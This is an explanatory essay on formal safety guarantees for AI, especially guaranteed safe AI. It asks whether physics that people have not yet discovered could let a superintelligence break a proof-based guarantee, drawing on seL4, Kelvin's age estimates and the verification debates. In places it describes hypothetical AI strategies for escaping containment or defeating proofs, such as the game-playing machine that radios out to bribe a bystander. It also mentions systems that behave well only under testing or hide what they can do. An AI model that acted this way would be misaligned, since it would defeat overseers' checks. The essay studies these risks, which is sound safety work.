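# Formal safety guarantees for AI and the possibility of undiscovered physics

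## What does a formal safety guarantee promise?

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to establish that a program, circuit or machine behaves as its designers specified. Engineers already apply it to aircraft controllers, microchips and small operating systems. Some AI researchers propose extending it to very capable AI, including superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual task, science included. Developers would release such a system only once they had a proof that it stays within stated safety limits. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gave this family of proposals its name.

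One doubt about the programme is that a superintelligence might discover and use physics that people don't know. A proof about the physical world starts from a mathematical description of it, which people write from the physics they do know. How much undiscovered physics would undermine such a proof depends first on what the proof guarantees.

### Proving instead of testing

A program that returns the larger of two 32-bit integers has 2⁶⁴ possible pairs of inputs. Testing them all at a billion pairs a second would take about 585 years, but proving the program correct is short work. The program compares the two numbers and returns the first if it is larger and the second otherwise, so the number it returns is always at least as large as the other. This proof covers every pair at once because it is based on the program's text, not on particular inputs.

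Proofs about real software run to thousands or millions of steps, too many for a human to check with confidence. People therefore write them in a formal language and use a program called a proof assistant, such as Lean, Coq or Isabelle, whose small core of code checks each step. According to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, Lean's core works from basic logical axioms and looks for gaps in the proof. Programmers have rewritten this core in several languages so that a bug in one version is unlikely to recur in another.

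Checking a proof is far easier than finding one. Dalrymple and colleagues estimate that an adequate checker would take a few hundred lines of human-written code. Nobody has to trust whoever found the proof, even if it was an AI system with doubtful motives, because the checker would reject any false step.

The case for proving AI systems safe rests on the limits of testing. Tests can show that a system fails, but passing them does not rule out failures the testers did not think to look for. Dalrymple and colleagues note that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before its release, yet users got around its safety precautions within a day. A more capable system might also recognise that it is being tested and behave well only during the test.

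### A model, a specification and a verifier

The claim about the larger of two integers concerns only inputs and outputs. Harm is different, since it happens out in the world, some way downstream of anything an AI system prints or any motor it switches on. To prove something about harm, one needs a mathematical account of what follows from each output. Guaranteed safe AI therefore has three components:

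- The world model is a mathematical description of how the system's actions change the world.
- The safety specification is a mathematical statement of which effects are acceptable, written in the vocabulary of the world model.
- The verifier is the procedure that produces or checks a proof that the system meets the specification, given the world model.

Every result that comes out of this arrangement has the same form: if the world behaves as model M says, then specification S holds.

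The appendix of the 2024 paper defines the guarantee formally. A policy π is the rule by which the AI system picks its actions from what it has observed so far. A world model m takes a state of the world and an action, and returns a set of probability distributions over what comes next. The specification ψ assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each pair (π, m), and the verifier computes or estimates that number. The system counts as guaranteed safe if the verifier's result for (π, m) falls in a permitted range. The policy, world model, specification and verifier are all mathematical objects, and the verifier has no means of comparing m with the actual world.

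The *Singapore Consensus* (2025), a list of research priorities from a conference with more than 100 participants from 11 countries, attaches the same condition to formal verification, which it says provides a 100% guarantee "given specified assumptions". It also repeats engineers' distinction between verification (did I build the system right?) and validation (did I build the right system?). Neither question quite covers whether the assumptions are true. A developer can meet the specification, and the specification can capture exactly what society wants, even though both rely on a wrong model of the world.

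### A vehicle that stops in 40 metres

A braking vehicle is a small example with all the parts of a formal guarantee. The automated vehicle travels at v = 20 metres per second (72 km/h). The world model has one law, which is that braking reduces the vehicle's speed by b = 5 metres per second every second. The specification requires the vehicle to stop within 40 metres of where the brakes engage.

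The proof uses school mechanics. After t seconds of braking the speed is v − bt, which reaches zero at t = v/b = 4 seconds. The distance covered by then is vt − ½bt², and substituting t = v/b gives v²/2b, or 400/10 = 40 metres. The specification holds, and any proof assistant would accept the argument.

Now suppose that the tyres have worn and the true deceleration is 4.5. The vehicle needs 400/9 = 44.4 metres to stop. It passes the 40-metre mark at about 6.3 metres per second, or 23 km/h, which is fast enough to hurt a pedestrian standing there. The proof is still correct and would pass the checker again after the accident, because it established only that the vehicle would stop within 40 metres if its deceleration was 5, not that its deceleration was 5.

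A wrong value for the braking deceleration b is a less serious mistake than a missing term, because anyone who doubts the value can measure it. A missing term is harder to notice. If the brakes engage half a second after the command, a vehicle travelling at 20 m/s covers another 10 metres before it starts to slow, and the stopping-distance formula v²/2b leaves out this delay. Measuring b more carefully would not reveal the omission.

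The usual remedy is to assume less. If the model assumes only that b is at least 4, the provable stopping distance rises to 50 metres, and the vehicle with worn tyres stops within it. The guarantee is now weaker but more robust. It still covers only the kind of variation that the modeller allowed for. A vehicle with both worn tyres and the half-second delay needs 54.4 metres, which is more than the guaranteed distance.

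### The demand that the model leave nothing out

Definition 3.1 of the 2024 paper turns these lessons into requirements. A guaranteed safe AI system is one equipped with a quantitative safety guarantee that a world model, a safety specification and a verifier jointly produce, where the developers may use a single model or specification, a set of them, or a probability distribution over them. Three criteria apply:

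1. The specification encodes society's criteria for acceptable risk, which people should ideally settle by collective deliberation.
2. The verifier provides a quantitative guarantee that the system satisfies the specification with respect to the world model. A proof certificate qualifies, as does a bound on the probability of failure or a guarantee that holds in the limit of unlimited computation.
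3. The world model covers "all potential future effects of the AI system and its environment" that bear on the specification and, where feasible, overapproximates them conservatively, as the 50-metre model did.

The third clause matters most for a question about physics. A verifier can establish the second clause by calculation, but not the third, which is a claim about how the model relates to the world. The verifier takes the model as given, so people have to establish the third clause as they would any other scientific claim, through measurement and argument.

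Dalrymple and colleagues require the world model to be only as detailed as the specification and the operating environment demand. The vehicle's model can leave out the colour of its paint because, as far as we know, colour has no significant physical effect on stopping distance. Every omission from a world model rests on a similar belief about what cannot matter. To decide which effects are relevant, the modeller must already know what effects exist.

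### World models from Level 0 to Level 5

Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety each kind would give if developers succeeded in building it.

- Level 0: there is no world model, and assumptions about the world stay implicit in the training data and the system's construction.
- Level 1: the world model is a trained simulator whose workings nobody can inspect.
- Level 2: a machine-learned system generates probabilistic causal models (sets of variables with equations for how each depends, with some chance, on its causes). People test it by checking that it gives enough credence to models that humans have made, such as those in the scientific literature.
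- Level 3: the world model is one or more probabilistic causal models, possibly machine-made, that human experts have audited in full.
- Level 4: the world model describes real phenomena and comes with a formal proof that it is a sound abstraction of fundamental physical laws.
- Level 5: there is no world model, and the specification must hold in every possible world.

New physics would pose little threat to a Level 5 guarantee, but such a guarantee could cover very little, because without a world model one can verify only relations between inputs and outputs, like the claim about the two integers. Nobody could prove at Level 5 that a vehicle stops within any given distance, since there are possible worlds without friction. Developers can mix levels within one system, using a strict model for the engineered parts and a looser one for, say, people's behaviour.

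Level 4 is the highest level at which a guarantee can concern harm, and the one that explicitly refers to fundamental physics. Its central concept is the sound abstraction, a simplified model that allows every behaviour the detailed system can show. The model may also allow behaviours that never occur, but this weakens the guarantee. If it leaves out any behaviour that does occur, a proof about the model no longer carries over to the system.

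A footnote in the paper gives this in symbols. Let X be the set of states of the detailed system and f: X → ΔX its dynamics, where ΔX is the set of probability distributions over X; for each state, f gives the chances of the states that may follow. Let A be a smaller set of abstract states with its own dynamics g: A → ΔA. An abstraction relation a: X → 𝒫A links the two by assigning to each detailed state the set of abstract states that can stand for it. The abstraction is sound if

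f ∘ a ⪯ a ∘ g

Composition reads from left to right, and the maps extend to sets and distributions in the natural way. On the left side, the detailed system takes a step under f, and then the map a translates the result into abstract terms. On the right side, a translates first, and then the abstract model takes a step under g. The sign ⪯ means that the right side must allow every result the left side can produce.

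For the vehicle, a state in X would record the temperature of the tyres, the pressure in the brake lines, the texture of the road and much else. The relation a keeps only position and speed. The abstract model then allows any deceleration of at least 4 metres per second squared. The abstraction is sound if no combination of tyre, brake and road in X ever produces a smaller deceleration.

Soundness is thus a relation between two mathematical descriptions, the simple model and the detailed system with its dynamics f. At Level 4, current physics supplies the detailed description, so a proof of soundness extends a guarantee from the simple model to the laws of physics as physicists have written them. Whether nature follows those laws remains an empirical question. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that physics is unfinished, and they would have the specification also require the system to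 stay where current theories are known to be accurate. They add that even perfect laws would not be enough. For instance, whether a molecule is toxic depends on facts about human cells that nobody can deduce from physics alone.

No one has built a Level 4 model of anything like the setting where a general AI system would act. The *Singapore Consensus* lists sound abstractions of physical laws among its research directions and describes them as still challenging to construct. Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark sat on its planning committee and also co-wrote the 2024 paper, so its support for the idea is not independent evidence.

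### What the verifier takes on trust

A guarantee about a real machine depends on several layers of assumptions. The table lists them for the braking vehicle, from most abstract to most open-ended.

| Layer | What the braking proof assumes | Could physics break it? |
|---|---|---|
| Proof checker | The logic is consistent and the checker accepts only valid proofs | No, apart from faults in the computer that runs the check |
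| Digital hardware | The brake controller's bits keep their values until the program changes them | Yes |
| Sensors | The speedometer reads 20 when the speed is 20, within a stated error | Yes |
| Equations of motion | Speed falls at the rate b, with no further terms | Yes |
| List of possible actions | The controller affects the world only through the brakes and other listed outputs | Yes |
| Closed world | Nothing outside the model affects where the vehicle stops | Yes |

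The closed-world assumption is the broadest, and in a sense it contains the four above it. It is also the easiest to overlook, because it seldom appears explicitly in the proof. A modeller lists the forces that act on the vehicle and implicitly assumes that there are no others.

The best-documented real case is seL4. It is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that controls the hardware and keeps programs separate. Its developers proved that the kernel's C code meets its specification and, on some types of processor, extended the proof to the binary code that the machine runs. They claim on the seL4 website that no other operating-system kernel has a higher level of assurance. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists the proofs' assumptions, which fall into two groups.

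Physics does not threaten the first group, which is code that people have reviewed by hand but not proved correct. It includes about 340 lines of assembly language on ARM processors and about 1,200 lines that start the system up. More proof work can shorten this part of the list, and has already shortened it. The kernel's original journal paper, *seL4*, also assumed a correct compiler, but users no longer need that assumption on processors where the proof extends to binary code.

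The second group concerns the physical machine. The developers assume that nobody has tampered with the hardware, that it runs within its operating conditions and that it works as the formal model predicts. If a cosmic ray flips a bit in memory, the proof no longer guarantees how the system will behave. The developers also assume that only the processor and its memory-management unit write to memory directly. Many other devices, such as network cards, can also do this through direct memory access, and a misbehaving one could overwrite the kernel even though every step of the proof is correct. In the table's terms, this is an assumption about the list of possible actions.

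The last item concerns the proof that secrets do not leak, which assumes that the hardware model captures every relevant channel through which information can travel. The developers write, "We know this not to be the case". A program can learn something about another program's secrets by timing how long operations take, and the model does not represent those timings. The proof is still valid for the channels in the model. The developers of perhaps the most thoroughly verified kernel in existence therefore publish it with a warning that one of its closed-world assumptions is false.

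seL4's developers are right to publish their list of assumptions. An engineer who wants to trust the system can examine a short list instead of many thousands of lines of code, which is a large gain even when some entries are doubtful. The developers think a failed assumption is much more likely to cause trouble than an undetected mistake in the proof. They also think further work could in theory eliminate each specific assumption on the list, but that some basic assumptions about the physical world will always remain and will have to be checked by other means. seL4 is a favourable case because it has only about 10,000 lines of C and runs on hardware designed to be predictable. An AI system that acts in laboratories, markets or power grids would need a much longer list.

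### Cheaper proofs and the same model

For most of the field's history, the obstacle to all this was the labour of writing proofs. Xu, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Theorem-Proving Agent over Abstract Syntax Tree*, count about 70,000 separate proof goals behind seL4, and about 140,000 over the project's history, because each revision of the code or its formal description creates new ones. In March 2026, *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* reported that language models still struggled to produce complete proofs, even when given well-formalised statements and all the relevant libraries. A month later, *PROMISE* described AI-assisted methods as "far from scaling to large verification developments".

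That judgement was out of date by July. Kan, Kan and Ertel (2026), in *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification*, tested an ordinary coding agent, Claude Code with the model Claude Opus 4.7, on the 4,257 lemmas at the core of Iris, a logic for reasoning about programs whose parts run at the same time and share memory. They deleted the experts' proofs and kept the statements. The agent proved every lemma in about 380 hours of model time, 79% of them at the first attempt. The earlier systems they list had proved between 12% and 48% of their targets, on easier material. The agent might have seen the published proofs in training, but it also proved 72 lemmas in Lean that had no Lean proof yet.

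Prices have also fallen. Xu and colleagues estimate that proving all of seL4's goals would cost $0.9 million to $1.8 million, assuming $12.60 a goal, the average reported for an earlier system on other benchmarks. On two benchmarks, their own agent cost 2.3 to 4.7 times less to run than a rival from Amazon. The business magazine Inc. Russia reports that an AI tool verified the Signal messenger's protocol in half a day for under $500, a task that had earlier taken three specialists five months.

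In November 2026 the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, which Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* says is probably more than humans have ever written in the language. Several independent checkers accepted it. The main theorems rest only on Lean's three standard axioms, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026), although the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a prize for the problem, still listed it as unsolved two days after the release.

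Three axioms are enough for a theorem about prime numbers because it doesn't describe a physical object. A theorem about a vehicle needs the same axioms plus the assumptions in the table, including b = 5 and the one about the speedometer. Someone must also decide what to prove. In the Iris experiment, people had written every statement, and Metz makes the same point in *Cyber Defence* about the start-ups that now build AI systems to verify commercial software. According to Inc. Russia, June Andronick and Gerwin Klein of the verification company Proofcraft warn that developers who also let AI write the specifications may gain a false sense of security. The software-testing company Antithesis spent millions of dollars on formal verification, and its own tests then found more faults in the verified code.

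Making proofs easier to produce does help with one part of the modelling. Showing that a simple model is a sound abstraction of known physics is itself a proof task, and Dalrymple and colleagues name its immense computational complexity as one of the main obstacles to Level 4. A strong enough prover might remove that obstacle, but it would not make the underlying physics more accurate. Given b = 5, it would prove the 40-metre theorem instantly, but someone would still have to test the vehicle on the road to learn that b is 4.5.

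## How does the objection from unknown physics run?

Guarantees in Dalrymple and colleagues' framework are conditional on a world model, but some advocates of proof have made a bolder claim. In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) call mathematical proof humanity's most powerful tool for controlling advanced AI. They argue that a system "cannot prove a mathematical falsehood or do what is provably impossible", however intelligent it becomes. Max Tegmark is a physicist at MIT and Steve Omohundro is an AI researcher, and both later co-wrote the 2024 paper on guaranteed safe AI.

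Under Tegmark and Omohundro's plan, any device that could do serious harm, such as a DNA synthesiser, a military drone or a chip that runs AI, would contain secure hardware that checks a proof of safety before letting the device act. An AI system could write the program and the proof, but not the proof checker. They compare these limits to laws of physics, since the hardware could no more run a forbidden program than the universe could contain a perpetual-motion machine. In *Provably Safe AI*, a talk from December 2023, Tegmark asks for harm to be "impossible according to the laws of physics", which even the smartest AI can never violate.

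Tegmark and Omohundro also argue, based on Gödel's completeness theorem, that only a proof of safety is enough. Let Γ be a set of axioms that describe a device and φ the statement that the device is safe. According to the theorem, if φ is true in every mathematical structure that satisfies Γ, then φ can be proved from Γ. So if φ has no such proof, some structure satisfies all the axioms but is unsafe. Since even the largest computer has a finite number of states, they conclude that a safety property without a proof must have some way of failing, and that a sufficiently powerful AI may well find it.

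However, the theorem covers only structures that satisfy Γ, and a real device might not satisfy it. Suppose Γ describes every state of a chip's memory but leaves out the chip's temperature. A proof from Γ then covers every sequence of memory states that Γ permits. An attacker who heats the chip may push it into a sequence that Γ does not permit, and the proof does not cover what happens next. Tegmark and Omohundro's warning that a capable adversary will find any gap applies to gaps in the axioms too.

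### Two meanings of "the laws of physics"

The objection from unknown physics generalises the example of the heated chip. It has five premises and a conclusion:

1. A verifier proves that the specification holds if the world behaves as the world model describes.
2. People write the world model from the physics they know.
3. An AI system's actions have whatever effects the actual laws of nature produce, including effects that nobody has written down.
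4. The actual laws may allow an effect that the world model excludes and that would break the specification.
5. A superintelligence may discover such an effect, have the means to produce it and have a reason to do so.
6. The proof therefore does not make it impossible for a superintelligence to break the specification.

The argument depends on the difference between premises 2 and 3. When Tegmark says that no AI can violate the laws of physics, he is right if he means the actual laws, whatever they turn out to be. But a proof can use only our statement of the laws, and an AI could violate that statement wherever it differs from the actual laws. Calling something "provably impossible" conflates the actual laws with our statement of them.

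Set notation makes the objection precise. Let N be the set of everything that could happen under the actual laws of nature once the system is running, M the set of everything the world model allows, and S the set of everything the specification accepts. The verifier proves that M ⊆ S, meaning that everything the model allows is acceptable. People want to know whether N ⊆ S, which follows if N ⊆ M, meaning that the model allows everything nature allows. This is the same condition as the soundness of an abstraction, with nature in place of the detailed description. But nobody can write nature down, so nobody can check by proof that N ⊆ M.

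Most undiscovered physics would therefore be harmless. To defeat the proof, an effect must be in N, outside M and outside S. Before 1930, nobody suspected that neutrinos existed, although trillions of them pass through every vehicle each second. A 1929 proof about braking distances would have left them out, and this would not have affected its conclusion.

Tegmark and Omohundro add that even if our universe were a computer simulation, faster-than-light travel would be provably impossible within it. Someone who had read the simulation's code and found the speed limit there could prove this. The inhabitants, who had no access to the code, could only infer it from what they had observed so far, as physicists infer the laws of nature, so their proof would be about the inferred code.

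### An air conditioner in the eleventh century

Premise 5 brings in superintelligence. An early account of the premise appears in *Cognitive uncontainability*, an article on Arbital, a website that explained ideas in mathematics and AI safety. An agent is cognitively uncontainable if people cannot foresee all the strategies it might use. It is strongly uncontainable if it knows facts that people do not and can use them to form strategies that people would not recognise as successful even after seeing them.

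The article's example is a person in the eleventh century who wants a cooler house. This person would understand a plan to bring in cold water from a nearby river, but even an accurate drawing of an air conditioner would mean nothing to them. They do not know that a gas heats up when compressed and cools when it expands, or that electricity can drive a compressor, so they have no reason to expect the machine to cool anything.

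The example poses a problem for any scheme in which the AI must submit its plans for checking. An eleventh-century proof checker whose world model included rivers, shade and wind but not refrigeration would accept a proof that the metal box leaves the room's temperature unchanged. The inspectors could study every part of the design beforehand and still not foresee what it would do.

There are two main reasons to expect strong uncontainability. First, some domains are rich and poorly understood, an obvious example being human psychology, where people keep discovering surprising ways to influence one another. Second, we can generalize from history. People in the tenth century could not have set limits on what the twentieth century would be able to do, even though both had the same kind of brain, and it would be a coincidence if ours were the first generation to know the true laws of the universe.

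However, some domains seem to be thoroughly understood. Chemical reactions rearrange electrons and leave atomic nuclei alone, so no mixture of non-radioactive reagents will turn lead into gold. The physicist Sean Carroll argues much more generally that we already know the laws behind everyday phenomena. A weaker argument comes from the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no sign of other civilisations. If physics allowed travel faster than light, the absence of visitors would be even harder to explain. But this counts only against effects that would be visible across a galaxy, not against an effect that operates inside a single chip.

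It is unclear how to turn these considerations into a probability. Someone who ran a superintelligence on an isolated computer with hardly any outputs might put the chance of having contained it at 20% or at 80%, and neither figure is plainly unreasonable. It is also unclear whether some useful parts of physics are beyond human understanding even when explained, as an air conditioner is beyond a chimpanzee. If so, people could not repair a world model after a surprise, because they could not write down the missing effect.

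### Proofs about symbols and proofs about machines

The underlying worry is older than any concern about superintelligence. *The Limits of Correctness* (Smith, 1985) begins with an incident on 5 October 1960, when the American early-warning station at Thule in Greenland reported a large Soviet missile attack. The officers who assessed the report doubted it, partly because the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York. The station had detected its own radar signals reflected from the rising Moon, a possibility its designers had not allowed for.

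Brian Cantwell Smith, a computer scientist at Xerox and Stanford, wrote the paper for a symposium on accidental nuclear war. He argues that a proof that the warning system was correct would not have prevented the false alarm. Every computer system works from a model of its surroundings, and every model leaves things out, because otherwise it would be too complicated to use. Some traffic lights, for example, detect waiting vehicles by their metal and may miss a bicycle because it contains too little iron. Actions, however, take place in the whole world, including the parts that the model leaves out.

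Smith pictures a computer on the left, the world on the right and the model between them. Mathematicians have a precise theory of how programs and descriptions relate to a model, and program verification grew out of it. Smith complains that no comparable theory explains how the model relates to the world. He also points out that a system has to be correct at every level that matters, from the hardware up, and that "we don't even know what all the relevant levels are".

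Three years later the philosopher James Fetzer developed a similar idea into an argument that program verification is impossible in principle. In *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness*, a 1989 account of the dispute, Barwise traces the argument to a claim by C. A. R. Hoare, one of the founders of the field. Hoare had written that all the consequences of running a program can in principle be found from its text "by means of purely deductive reasoning". Fetzer replied that this is true of algorithms, which are abstract, but that a program running on a machine is part of a physical system, whose behavior we can know only empirically, and so with some uncertainty.

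Before Fetzer attacked verification, De Millo, Lipton and Perlis had argued in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* that proofs about programs would never play the part in software engineering that proofs play in mathematics. In Barwise's summary, mathematicians weed out bad proofs by reading one another's work, but nobody would read thousands of long, dull proofs about programs. Proof assistants now do much of that checking, but this does not resolve Fetzer's objection, which would apply even to a proof with no mistakes.

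Fetzer's article provoked many angry letters and a few careful replies. Bevier and two co-authors answered that the gap between a physical logic gate and its mathematical counterpart is too small to matter. They said that anyone who denied that mathematics could usefully describe a gate would have to give up physical science as well. They described the aim of verification as highly accurate prediction, not mathematical certainty. John Dobson and Brian Randell, whom the journal's editor had asked to put the dispute in perspective, thought that verification researchers had oversold their work and that Fetzer had overlooked the difference between what makes a program correct and what gives us evidence that it is. They agreed with him that the hypothesis that a program will run correctly "can never be proven, only falsified".

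Barwise, a logician, takes a position between the two camps. He warns of a "Fallacy of Identification", which is mistaking a mathematical model for the thing it describes. But he also thinks Fetzer's conclusion is too gloomy. Nobody can prove that the mathematics of bridges fits real bridges either, and engineers are still justified in relying on it. He says our models of computers are rather good by the usual standards of applied mathematics.

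These replies seem to answer Fetzer's pessimism, but they give up the certainty that Hoare had promised. They also depend on Barwise's qualification that a good model corresponds to the real thing "at least in normal circumstances". That qualification matters more for AI than it did in 1989. A logic gate behaves like its mathematical counterpart at the voltages and temperatures it was designed for. A company that runs a payroll has no reason to leave that range, but a hostile superintelligence might look for voltages at which the correspondence fails.

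Tegmark and Omohundro praise the work of Nancy Leveson, a specialist in the safety of engineered systems. Leveson herself wrote, in a magazine column that the blogger egdaylight quotes, that formal verification "can show only the consistency of two formal models".

### The objection applied to AI

Critics of guaranteed safe AI have revived the argument in a more practical form. They predict that nobody will obtain strong guarantees about how AI systems behave in the physical world. They think proofs will, at best, cover rough approximations of that behaviour over short periods.

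Current engineering practice supports this objection. NASA's engineers used formal methods to check the digital design of the vision system that helped the Perseverance rover land on Mars in 2021. The checks covered the chip's logic, but not the parachute, the dust or the landing itself. Makers of self-driving cars also verify parts of their software, but none offers a proof that the car will not crash.

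The proposals for AI are far more ambitious. Tegmark and Omohundro want biochemical design programs to produce only designs that are provably safe for humans. Predicting exactly what a new virus would do to a person would require modeling the virus, the person's cells and the immune system, perhaps over years. Biologists have simulated a very simple bacterial cell for minutes at a time, but a human body has tens of trillions of cells, most of them far more complicated.

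Proponents answer that a safety proof does not need an exact prediction. In the notation above, M only has to contain N. A cautious model could classify a DNA sequence as dangerous if it codes for any protein that might help a virus get into a human cell. This check compares the sequence's proteins with those on the surface of human cells, which is much easier than simulating a body. Because the rule is so cautious, it would also forbid some useful gene therapies.

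This answers the complaint about complexity well, but only if the list of ways DNA can do harm is complete. Someone could use the editing tool CRISPR to insert a harmful sequence directly into a cell's genome. A model that covers only how viruses enter cells would classify that sequence as safe. CRISPR is a standard laboratory technique, so this example requires no new physics or biology.

### Three kinds of missing physics

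The CRISPR case and the air conditioner are different kinds of failure, but much of the debate treats them as the same. The table distinguishes three ways physics can be missing from a world model.

| Kind | Example | What would correct the model |
|---|---|---|
| Omitted known physics: an effect that physicists know about but the modeller left out | The Moon's radar echo at Thule | Adding the effect |
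| Unrecognised consequence: a phenomenon that follows from known laws but that nobody has derived or observed | Superconducting ceramics before 1986 | Deriving the model properly from the known laws |
| New fundamental law: a particle, force or principle absent from present physics | An unknown force that a computer chip could produce | Changing the laws |

Smith's example belongs in the first row because American engineers had bounced radar signals off the Moon in 1946, so somebody could have warned the designers at Thule. The critics of guaranteed safe AI also mostly have known physics in mind. They think the world contains too many relevant effects to list and too much detail to calculate.

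Fetzer's argument applies equally to all three kinds because it rests on the uncertainty of all empirical knowledge. It therefore gives no more reason to worry about an undiscovered force than about a loose wire.

Arbital's definition likewise requires only that the agent know something we don't. In the article's example of the eleventh-century observer, the air conditioner depends on laws that nobody had yet discovered. Another example in the article is noughts and crosses, where even a perfect player can only draw against a competent human. But the machine might switch its transistors to send out radio waves, get onto the internet and offer a bystander $20,000 to punch its opponent. This plan uses only textbook physics, yet it would defeat any proof that assumed the machine could do nothing except mark one of the nine squares.

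Unrecognised consequences of known laws are easy to mistake for new laws, because both are surprising. In 1986 Georg Bednorz and Alex Müller found a ceramic that loses all electrical resistance at a higher temperature than most physicists had thought likely. The quantum mechanics of electrons, then about 60 years old, did not have to change, but nobody had worked out that it allowed this.

The difference matters because the soundness proof behind a Level 4 world model would cover everything the known laws allow, including consequences that nobody has recognised. If some arrangement of matter could break the model's rules, the attempt to prove soundness would fail, and the failure might help identify that arrangement. The same applies to omitted known physics, as long as the detailed description includes the relevant objects and starting conditions. Only a new fundamental law would defeat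 a correct Level 4 proof that described the whole situation. Nobody has such a proof for a general AI system, so in practice all three kinds of missing physics remain a threat.

Tegmark and Omohundro take seriously the risk that a model omits known physics. They describe an attack in which someone hides a tiny capacitor in a chip. A rare instruction charges the capacitor a little at a time, until it opens a back door that is not in the chip's digital design. They suggest guarding against tampering with sensors for temperature, electric and magnetic fields, radiation, acceleration and pressure, and they would like a proof that the device detects "every physically possible attack". But engineers can build sensors only for quantities that physics already describes. Such a proof would cover every attack that is possible according to known physics.

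### Every safety method makes assumptions

The most general reply is that the objection applies to every way of making AI safe. Developers who rely on testing assume the system will behave in use as it did in the tests, and those who rely on training assume the values it appears to have learned will persist in new situations. Both assumptions could be false, and people often leave them unstated. The builders of a formal world model have to write their assumptions down, as seL4's developers did, so others can correct them.

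This is a largely convincing defence of the method. An explicit model is most useful for catching omissions of known physics, because a specialist who reads it may notice what is missing. A radar engineer might well have noticed that the Moon was missing from a list of everything that could return a signal to Thule.

Stating assumptions explicitly is less helpful against undiscovered physical laws. The modeller can write "no other forces act on this device", but a reader still won't know which other force to look for. Testing has one advantage here because it uses the real machine, so any unknown physics that affects the machine's ordinary operation is present during the test. But neither a test nor a proof would reveal an effect that appears only when a superintelligence deliberately produces it.

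The reply does not justify the word "impossible". If every method rests on assumptions about the world, so does proof, and a proof about a physical device rules out harm only under those assumptions. Tegmark and Omohundro concede part of this in their list of open problems, where they write that a mathematical description of a physical system is an approximation and that researchers still have to find limits on its errors. This task is hard but well defined for known physics, because researchers can compare a simple description with a more detailed one. They can't check for errors caused by an undiscovered law this way, because they don't have a description that includes it.

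Tegmark also ends his talk with a weaker demand than he starts with. He proposes that advanced AI should be illegal without provable safety bounds, or "without quantitative safety bounds at least", much as regulators require figures on the side effects of drugs. Unlike a claim of impossibility, a quantitative bound can allow for some doubt about the model.

Proponents who answered their critics in 2025 gave up the stronger claim and do not promise complete safety. They recommend the approach for fields with well-established science, such as electricity grids and supply chains, but not for chatbots. They would also have a runtime monitor compare the model's predictions with what happens, and hand control to a simpler backup system if the two diverge.

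They also restrict the approach to AI systems that are too dangerous to use with today's safety methods but not capable enough to discover and exploit new physical principles by computation alone. For these systems, premise 5 fails for new fundamental laws, so the objection loses its most troubling case. The objection still applies to omitted known physics and unrecognised consequences, since a system can exploit both without discovering any new principle.

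But the limit also excludes much of what people mean by superintelligence, and someone has to establish that a particular system falls within it. No proof about the system's outputs would show that it cannot make discoveries in physics. Developers would have to judge that from tests, and a capable system might hide what it can do.

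## Has unmodelled physics defeated proofs and calculations before?

Several careful calculations have failed because their models lacked some piece of physics. Two of the most famous are by William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, who helped found thermodynamics. In 1862 he calculated upper limits on the ages of the Sun and the Earth. Both limits were far too low, but for different reasons.

### Kelvin and the age of the Sun

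Kelvin estimated how long the Sun could have shone at its present rate. Energy cannot come from nothing, so the answer depended on how much the Sun started with. Chemical burning could not have been the source, because even the most energetic reaction he knew of would have kept a body of the Sun's mass shining for only about 3,000 years. If the Sun formed from smaller bodies that fell together under gravity, their collisions would have produced enough heat for at least 10 million years, and possibly for 100 million if the Sun is much denser at its centre.

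Thomson concluded in the article, part of which appears in his *Popular Lectures and Addresses* (1889), that the Sun had most probably shone for less than 100 million years and almost certainly for less than 500 million. The Sun is about 4.6 billion years old, roughly 46 times the first limit and nine times the second.

The Sun gets its energy by fusing hydrogen into helium. Fusion depends on forces inside the atomic nucleus, and in 1862 nobody knew that atoms had nuclei. Kelvin's error therefore came from a fundamental law that had not yet been discovered. MacTutor's *Kelvin on the sun*, a page in an online archive on the history of mathematics, comments that he could not have found the correct theory before physicists discovered the structure of the atom.

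Kelvin did qualify his forecast of the Sun's future. People could not go on enjoying its light for many million years, he wrote, "unless sources now unknown to us are prepared in the great storehouse of creation". He did not attach this reservation to his estimate of the Sun's past, although it applied just as well there, and it had no effect on his numbers. Like the developers of seL4, he told his readers about an assumption that might be false, but they could not work out how much wider his limits should have been.

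### Perry and the age of the Earth

Kelvin's calculation for the Earth is in *On the Secular Cooling of the Earth*, also written in 1862. He assumed that the Earth began as molten rock at a uniform temperature, became solid, and has since lost heat only by conduction. A cold outer layer grows thicker as time passes, so the older the Earth is, the more slowly the temperature rises as one digs down. Let T₀ be the starting temperature, t the time since the Earth became solid and κ the thermal diffusivity of rock, which measures how quickly heat spreads through it. The rise in temperature per metre of depth near the surface is then

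G = T₀ / √(πκt)

which gives an age of t = T₀²/(πκG²). Measurements underground put G at about 36 °C per kilometre. With T₀ = 3,900 °C and κ = 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ square metres per second, the age comes to about 98 million years. Kelvin knew that his values for rock were rough, so he allowed anything from 20 million to 400 million years. The Earth is about 4.5 billion years old, 11 times his upper limit.

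According to the usual story, radioactivity explains Kelvin's mistake. Ernest Rutherford, a pioneer of nuclear physics, helped spread this story. In a 1904 lecture, with Kelvin in the audience, he tactfully said that Kelvin had limited the Earth's age provided that nobody discovered a new source of heat, and then presented radium as such a source.

*John Perry's Neglected Critique of Kelvin's Age for the Earth* (England, Molnar and Richter, 2007) tests this explanation by adding the Earth's radioactive heat to Kelvin's model, which hardly changes his answer. Conduction through rock is so slow that in 100 million years only heat from roughly the outer 100 kilometres reaches the surface, and most of the radioactive heat comes from deeper down. Kelvin was wrong to assume that the Earth had no undiscovered source of heat, but this assumption had little effect on his estimate.

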